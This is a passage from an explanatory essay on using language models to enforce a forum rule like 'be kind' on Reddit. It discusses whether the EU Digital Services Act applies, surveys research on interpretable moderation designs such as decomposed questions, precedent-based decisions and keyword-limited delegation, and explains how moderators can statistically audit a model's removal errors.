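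It is much less clear whether the rights apply to decisions by volunteer moderators. The Act defines content moderation as something that "providers of intermediary services" do. On Reddit the provider is the company, so it clearly has these duties when it removes a post under its sitewide rules. When a volunteer removes a comment for being unkind, the member would have to show that the volunteer's decision counts as Reddit's and that the forum's rule counts as one of Reddit's terms.

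There are decent arguments both for and against applying the Act to volunteer moderators' decisions. The volunteers aren't employees, they write their own rules, and Reddit could hardly defend the reasoning behind every removal in more than 100,000 communities. But Reddit gives them the power to remove posts, supplies their tools and makes them follow a code of conduct. If their decisions fell entirely outside the Act, a platform could avoid most of its duties by leaving moderation to volunteers. Husovec's account of the definition doesn't settle the question.

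The answer also affects whether members can take a dispute outside the platform. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* describes independent bodies where people can challenge a platform's decision, though the outcome isn't binding. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues conclude from 2025 data that the system already has some value, but that platforms limit it by not participating or sharing information enough. Two of the five authors work for one of these bodies, so they have an interest in its success. Even a cooperative platform might tell such a body that the exercise forum's removals weren't the platform's own decisions.

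Rules Hub could make that position harder to defend. With Automod, Reddit's software applies a condition that a volunteer wrote, and Reddit doesn't judge whether a comment is acceptable. With Rules Hub, the volunteer writes "be kind", but a system that Reddit supplies determines whether the lifter was unkind and may remove the comment before any volunteer sees it. A regulator or court could reasonably treat that as moderation by Reddit. Members in the EU would then have a right to a reason and a human-supervised appeal when the model classified their comments as unkind, even if they had no such right when a volunteer made that decision.

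## Designs that keep part of the decision readable

Moderators can limit what a language model decides when they enforce the rule "be kind." They can ask the model a few narrow questions, use it only to write a pattern rule, or let it act only on comments that match a pattern. Each design keeps a different part of the decision readable. Much of the evidence about these designs comes from tests on hate speech, which is narrower than unkindness.

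### Several narrow questions

Suppose the exercise forum stops asking the model whether a comment is unkind and asks three other questions:

1. Does the comment talk to or about someone in the discussion?
2. Does it insult or belittle a person, as opposed to criticising what they did?
3. Is the writer only quoting or reporting someone else's words?

The software asks the model each question in a separate prompt. It then applies a rule the moderators wrote, which flags a comment if the answers are yes, yes and no. The table gives the correct answers for the five comments that the word list handled badly.

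| Comment | In the discussion? | Insults or belittles? | Only quoting? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's "You're an idiot. Give up." | Yes | Yes | No | Flag |
| A friend's "You're an idiot. Give up." | Yes | Yes | No | Flag |
| "How sweet that you tried. Perhaps walking is more your level." | Yes | Yes | No | Flag |
| The beginner's report quoting the insult | Yes | Yes | Yes | Leave up |
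| "Your form is terrible. Use less weight or you'll hurt your back." | Yes | No | No | Leave up |

If the model answers correctly, the rule gets four of the five right but still flags the friend's joke. A fourth question, about whether the two people are joking with each other, might help if the software also gives the model the thread.

If the model wrongly flags the lifter's warning, the moderator can see in the log that it answered yes to the second question, and so knows which answer to dispute. This record is more faithful than an explanation the model writes about its own verdict, because the rule uses only the three answers. Moderators also regain exact control over the rule. If they decide to send quoted insults to the queue, they can apply the new rule to last month's stored answers and list the comments it would affect, without running the model again.

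But nobody can see why the model answered yes. The effect of rewording a question is also as hard to predict as the effect of rewording "be kind", though it can't affect the other two questions because each has its own prompt.

The second question also has to ask about the same person as the first. In the Santa Monica argument, someone accused another member of working for Dell and then insulted Dell. Without that link between the questions, the answers would be yes, yes and no, and the rule would flag the comment even though the insult wasn't aimed at anyone in the discussion.

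Splitting the question can also make the model miss more violations. The rule catches an unkind comment only if all three answers are right. If each answer is right 95% of the time and the mistakes are independent, the rule catches 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%, of unkind comments.

Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) tested this design in *To Jev or Not?* with ten models on four collections of texts labelled for hate speech. They compared asking each model for a direct verdict with asking it two or three questions and combining the answers with a fixed rule. Splitting the question significantly improved the results in 6 of 40 comparisons and made them worse in 14. Neither of the two commercial language models tested, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, improved significantly on any collection.

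The improvements came mostly from models that had been flagging far too many comments. One small model had called almost every comment in a collection hateful, and asking it separate questions corrected 1,255 of its false positives. In nearly all of these cases, it still labeled the comment abusive but answered that the abuse wasn't aimed at anyone's identity. The losses often came from one question that the model answered badly. Another small model, Decider, caught 76% of the hateful texts in one collection when asked directly, but 17% when the decision was split into separate questions.

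*xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) asks a model ten questions about each text, such as whether it contains a slur and whether the writer endorses the hateful message or merely quotes it. This method separated hateful texts from others better than a direct question did in 37 of 40 comparisons, across eight open models and five collections of texts. A computer, rather than the researchers, worked out the rule for combining the answers. It used thousands of labelled texts to build a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no branches that each end in a verdict. The direct question didn't use those labelled texts, so they may account for some of the improvement. The settings also allow a tree to have up to 100 endpoints, and a tree that size would be about as hard to read as a very long Automod configuration.

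A forum without thousands of labelled comments should probably not expect better accuracy from splitting the rule "be kind" into separate questions. Its main reason to split the rule is the record of answers this leaves. But Paschalides and colleagues warn against treating those answers as verified reasons for punishing someone, since nobody has checked whether each one is right.

### Using a model only to write the rule

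A language model can also help write a pattern rule and then take no part in applying it. vibe-mod's *A field guide to deterministic moderation* describes a Reddit app that works this way. According to vibe-mod's *Terms of Service* (2026), the app is a hackathon entry and not an official Reddit product.

A moderator might type "Send brand-new accounts' short posts to the mod queue." The model prompts the moderator to define "brand-new," and the moderator picks 24 hours. The app then displays the finished rule, which sends posts under 40 words from accounts less than 24 hours old to the queue. Once the moderator approves it, ordinary code applies the rule to every post without the model.

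This gives moderators almost everything they had with Automod. They can read the rule, and it doesn't change when a company replaces its model. Moderators who can't write YAML get the same control as those who can. The app also previews a rule on recent posts, runs it for 24 hours without letting it act, and lets moderators undo any action within 30 days. Undo would have helped the moderator who repaired the steroid rule, since changing an Automod rule doesn't restore what it has already removed.

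If the moderator reads the translated rule carefully, it doesn't matter much that nobody can see how the model produced it. In one of the app's own examples, "posts with excessive emojis" becomes a rule about posts in which more than 20% of the characters are non-ASCII, meaning outside a basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation marks. Russian and Japanese letters are also outside that set, so the rule would send almost any post in Russian to the queue. A moderator who knows what "non-ASCII" means can see this before switching the rule on, which would be much harder with a prompt.

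In another example, the app turns "Send off-topic posts to the mod queue" into a check for the words "off-topic" in a post's flair, the topic label attached to it. The check therefore misses off-topic posts that nobody has labelled that way.

"Be kind" has the same problem. The finished rule can check features such as a post's length, links and wording, and the account's age. The model could write a much longer list of insults than a volunteer would, but no list would catch "How sweet that you tried." In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, prompts caught far more unwanted comments than rules did, and a forum that uses a model only to write rules gives up most of that advantage.

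vibe-mod's developers don't report how often the translations match what moderators meant, and no independent test has measured it. The approach is cheap to try, at about $0.0003 per rule by their estimate.

### Extracting word patterns from past decisions

Moderators can also look for readable patterns in a community's past decisions. Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) did this for large subreddits in *Decoding the Rule Book*, using comments that moderators removed in 2016 and 2017 and an equal number of other comments.

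Kim and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each subreddit to predict whether moderators would remove a comment. An ordinary classifier processes the whole comment at once, which makes it hard to tell how much any phrase contributed. The researchers instead cut each training comment into two pieces at random. "You asked a stupid question" might become "a stupid" and "You asked … question". The classifier, a version of the small language model BERT, scored each piece separately and was trained so that the two scores together predicted the moderators' decision. This training enabled it to give meaningful scores to fragments.

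The researchers then gave the classifiers phrases of one to nine words and recorded the scores, which run from 0 to 1, in a large table with a row for each phrase and a column for each of 60 subreddits. For example, "Russian" scored 0.96 on r/politics, where people used it to accuse each other of being spies, and averaged 0.56 elsewhere.

To find out how much of the moderators' behaviour the phrases captured, the researchers compared several classifiers on comments from 97 subreddits.

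| Classifier | F1 score |
|---|---|
| BERT reading the whole comment | 0.81 |
| The new method, reading the comment in two pieces | 0.80 |
| The new method, averaging scores for three-word phrases | 0.69 |
| ChatGPT, told the subreddit's name | 0.70 |
| ChatGPT, given the subreddit's rules | 0.68 |

The score for three-word phrases matters most because moderators would be reading short phrases. These phrases predicted removals about as well as ChatGPT, but clearly worse than a classifier that uses the whole comment. All the scores measure agreement with moderators, so they don't show how often predictions from the phrases matched those of the ordinary BERT classifier.

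The table is most useful for comparing communities that state the same norm. Kim and colleagues grouped phrases whose scores rose and fell together across subreddits, and found nine kinds of personal attack. Direct insults to someone's intelligence, such as "you are an idiot", scored 0.84 on average. Phrases typical of intrusive advice scored only 0.57, and their score was much lower in one subreddit than in the others. Kim and colleagues suggest that people come to that subreddit for advice. Two forums with the rule "be civil" could treat the lifter's warning quite differently, and a newcomer could not learn this from either rules page.

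Some of the patterns would probably surprise the moderators. On r/Games, place names such as "San Francisco" and "Utah" had high scores, apparently because its moderators were strict about off-topic comments. The word "mod" also had a high score in many subreddits. The researchers generated 50 comments that mentioned moderators without criticising them, and 16 of the 60 classifiers predicted that moderators would remove all 50.

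Kim and colleagues checked this against real comments. In 16% of the subreddits, moderators had removed more than 90% of the comments in the data that mentioned "mod". The researchers had made removed comments half of their data, while only about 5% of comments on Reddit are typically removed. If the 90% comes from this balanced data, it overstates the actual removal rate. It would mean nine removed comments for each one that stayed up, but Reddit has 19 surviving comments for each removed one. Correcting for this gives nine removals for every 19 survivors, a removal rate of about 32%, which is still more than six times the usual rate.

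These patterns show moderators what they have tended to remove, which can help them debate what they should remove. But a phrase's score, unlike a condition in an Automod rule, doesn't settle whether something is removed. "Utah" only makes removal more likely, and some patterns may be coincidences. The method also ignores the surrounding thread.

Moderators could in principle use the same method to study a language model. They would have the model apply "be kind" to many old comments, train a classifier to imitate its verdicts, and identify the phrases that most influence the classifier. They would need a lot of comments (the smallest community in the study had 2,600 and the median about 18,000), and the classifier might not make the same mistakes as the model.

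### Deciding by precedent

Another design replaces the written rule with a library of decided cases. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) tested a version in which the software finds the 15 past comments most similar to the new one. A language model judges whether each is a precedent for the new comment, and the precedents' outcomes then determine the decision. If the model picks four old comments about bad squats as precedents for the lifter's warning, and moderators left all four up, the warning stays up.

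A moderator or member can therefore trace a decision to particular cases. The lifter could argue that a cited comment had mocked someone's body, while the warning criticised only a squat, which is much easier than arguing about what "kind" means. If moderators agree that blunt criticism of technique is fine, they can record that by changing the outcomes of the old cases that went the other way. Moderators and members still can't see how the software measures similarity, or why the model accepts one case and rejects another.

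Chen and Zhang tested the design on removals from three subreddits and on toxicity ratings by two groups of people. In all five tests, the models matched the real decisions more often when given precedents than when given written guidelines. The difference was statistically significant in four, where it ranged from 21 to 33 percentage points. The largest gain was on r/Games. On r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask whether they behaved badly, the gain was 11 points and could have been due to chance.

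The researchers also had 95 people make the decisions in place of the models, and the results depended on whether the precedents were binding. In the same four tests, people were significantly more accurate than with guidelines when the outcomes of the chosen cases settled the decision, but no more accurate when they saw the same cases and could decide as they liked. On r/AmItheAsshole, only the non-binding version helped. The researchers didn't run this comparison with models, but past cases can help a model even when they aren't binding. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Jev gave the correct answer under Facebook's hate-speech policies 29% of the time from the written policies alone and 52% when it also saw similar past cases.

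A citation is much less informative if the model adds it after making a decision. After each decision, Majumdar and colleagues asked their models to quote the parts of Bluesky's policy that had led to it. Such a quotation can still help a reader check the decision.

Lu, Li and colleagues go further in *Case as Judge* (2026) and remove the language model from the final step. They work at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, and tested their system on posts that set men and women against each other. A model first summarises a post's main claim and copies out any suspicious passages. The software then finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000, and each case that is similar enough counts as a vote for its own label. If no case is similar enough, a human reviews the post. This is a useful safeguard because a model given only the rule "be kind" will produce a verdict on any post,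 however unusual.

The researchers then changed the policy, which altered the correct label for a fifth of the posts. They updated the labels in the library without changing the software. Average precision fell only from 84.6% to 82.9%, while the best competing system fell from 79.5% to 66.0%. But people have to do the relabelling, and if the changes were spread evenly, they affected about 8,000 cases in the library. Xiaohongshu had 20 expert moderators to label its posts, and few volunteer teams could match that. A small forum would have to start with a few hundred cases, so many new comments would have no close precedent.

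The cited cases can also vary. When Lu and colleagues had general-purpose models write the summaries five times, the five most similar cases changed at least once for between 8% and 23% of posts, depending on the model and the type of post. A member who asked twice which cases had counted against a comment could get two different lists. Lu and colleagues avoided this by training their own model, whose summaries always led to the same five cases.

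### Restricting when the model acts alone

The simplest safeguard is to let the model send comments to the review queue but not remove them. A moderator then makes every removal and can give a reason for it, though no one examines the comments the model passes. This adds work for moderators, so it would help to know where the model is reliable enough to act without them.

In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022), people mark out these areas with keywords. The software acts only when a comment contains a chosen keyword and the model classifies it as toxic. On the exercise forum, moderators could reuse their old list of "idiot", "moron", "pathetic" and "terrible". The model could then remove the stranger's insult by itself and would probably leave the beginner's report and the lifter's warning alone. If it flagged "How sweet that you tried",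 the comment would go to the queue because it contains none of the four words.

Moderators can read the keyword list to see which comments the model can act on without review. The software can't remove a comment about entrenched habits on its own if the comment contains none of the keywords, however the model classifies it. A moderator who finds that the model misjudges comments containing "terrible" can delete that word from the list and know that the model will no longer act alone on comments that contain no other keyword. The model's judgment of comments that do contain a keyword is as opaque as before.

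Lai and colleagues had a practical reason to want such a limit. They had once run a version of their model on a subreddit to report toxic comments, and the moderators asked them to shut it down because it reported so many harmless ones. A stricter threshold didn't solve the problem. In a set of Reddit comments, only 58% of those the model rated at least 93% likely to be toxic were actually toxic.

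In one study, 240 crowdworkers chose keywords for either Wikipedia or Reddit comments. Most chose keywords to be used with a model, while the rest wrote ordinary keyword rules. The model had been trained on Wikipedia comments, so only the Wikipedia task matched its training data. On both sites, the keywords and model together were more precise than the model alone. They also outperformed the ordinary keyword rules on Wikipedia, but not on Reddit, where the model was weaker.

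On Wikipedia, one of the most productive keywords was "you". No moderator could put "you" on an ordinary blocklist, but the model was good at distinguishing personal attacks from harmless uses of the word. On Reddit, showing people the words that most often influenced the model made their choices slightly worse. Many picked a common swear word that Reddit users often write without meaning harm.

The model in this study is much weaker than current ones, which would probably compare better with keyword rules on Reddit. The participants also weren't moderators, and people who know a community might choose better keywords.

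Software can use the model's confidence as the threshold instead, but moderators can't read that threshold, and it works well only for some models and tasks. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Jev was at least 80% confident about 72% of its decisions on Bluesky posts, and 94% of those were right. In six Reddit communities, it was that confident about 45% of its decisions, and just under 80% of those were right. Laya was that confident about only 2% of its decisions in the same communities, and half of those decisions were wrong. A platform can't choose a sensible threshold without checking a model's decisions on the community's own comments.

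### Auditing instead of reading

Moderators who can't read how a model decides can still measure how often it is wrong. Rules Hub's logs and its preview on older posts may give them some of the data they need. Moderators can use such an audit to judge whether the software is good enough to keep, though it won't let the lifter predict whether a particular comment will stay up.

Suppose members post 10,000 comments on the exercise forum, and 200 of them are unkind. The model flags 80% of the unkind comments and 2% of the others, and the software removes everything the model flags.

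| | Removed | Left up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unkind | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Acceptable | 196 | 9,604 | 9,800 |
| Total | 356 | 9,644 | 10,000 |

The model is right about almost 98% of the comments, but only 160 of the 356 it removes are unkind, a precision of about 45%. More than half of the people who lose a comment have done nothing wrong, because unkind comments are so rare here. If 500 of the comments were unkind, the same model would remove 400 correctly and 190 by mistake, a precision of about 68%. A model can therefore work well on a hostile political forum and badly on a friendly one.

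Moderators don't know these totals in advance, so they have to estimate them from a sample. Suppose the forum switches to a better model, which removes 5,000 comments over the following year. The moderators pick 200 of these at random, read them, and decide that 30 should have stayed up. Their estimate of the error rate is 30 out of 200, or 15%. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200) ≈ 0.049

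or about 5 percentage points. The true rate is therefore probably between 10% and 20%, which means that the software wrongly removed somewhere between 500 and 1,000 comments. With a sample of 50 the margin would be about 10 points, and to reduce it to 2.5 points the moderators would have to read 800.

The sample has to be random. A sample of removals that members complained about would probably include an unusually large share of mistakes, and it would leave out everyone who never noticed that a comment was gone.

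Moderators can't find missed violations by sampling removals, because those comments are still up. They need a separate sample of the comments that stayed up, which is harder because violations there are so rare. In the table, 40 of the 9,644 surviving comments (about 0.4%) are unkind. A random sample of 200 would contain fewer than one on average and would have a 44% chance of containing none. Finding none in 200 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, or about 145 missed comments. Even if the moderators knew that 160 of the removals were right, the model's recall could be anywhere from about 52% to 100%.

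If the platform shares the model's scores, moderators can search for missed violations more efficiently. Suppose 644 of the surviving comments scored just below the threshold for removal, and 30 of the 40 missed violations are among them. A random sample of 200 from this group would contain about nine violations, enough for a rough estimate. The moderators would still have to sample the other 9,000 comments and estimate the two groups separately, because the model can also score a violation far below the threshold.

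An audit depends on moderators' judgments, and moderators often disagree about kindness. If a second moderator reads the same 200 removals and finds 44 mistakes instead of 30, the estimate rises from 15% to 22%, a bigger difference than the margin of error. The team can report both figures or discuss the comments the moderators disagreed on. They should also mix in some comments that stayed up and hide the model's verdicts and explanations, which could influence the reviewers.

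A low overall error rate can hide unfair treatment of a small group. Suppose 20 of the 200 sampled removals are in one dialect, and 8 of those 20 were mistakes. The error rate for that dialect is 40% in the sample, but with so few comments the true rate could be from about 20% to 60%. The moderators would have to read more removals in that dialect to find out whether the problem is serious.

An audit also measures one model, with one prompt, on the comments posted at the time, so moderators have to repeat it when the company replaces the model. Paschalides and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol the same definition and the same social media posts. Luna caught 94% of the hateful posts, but only 49% of its flags were right. Sol caught 78%, and 64% of its flags were right. If a forum audited Luna and then unknowingly switched to Sol, it would overestimate its wrongful removals and underestimate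 the abuse it missed.

The moderators' old sample of 200 removals isn't enough to check the new model, because it contains only comments that the old model removed, and the new model may make its mistakes on comments that the old one left up. Moderators can do a quicker check by running both models on the same month's comments and reading only the ones where the models disagree. If the models agree on 9,850 out of 10,000 comments, moderators can read the other 150 in an evening and learn which model is right more often. They still need a new random sample to estimate the new model's error rate, because this comparison misses mistakes that both models make.
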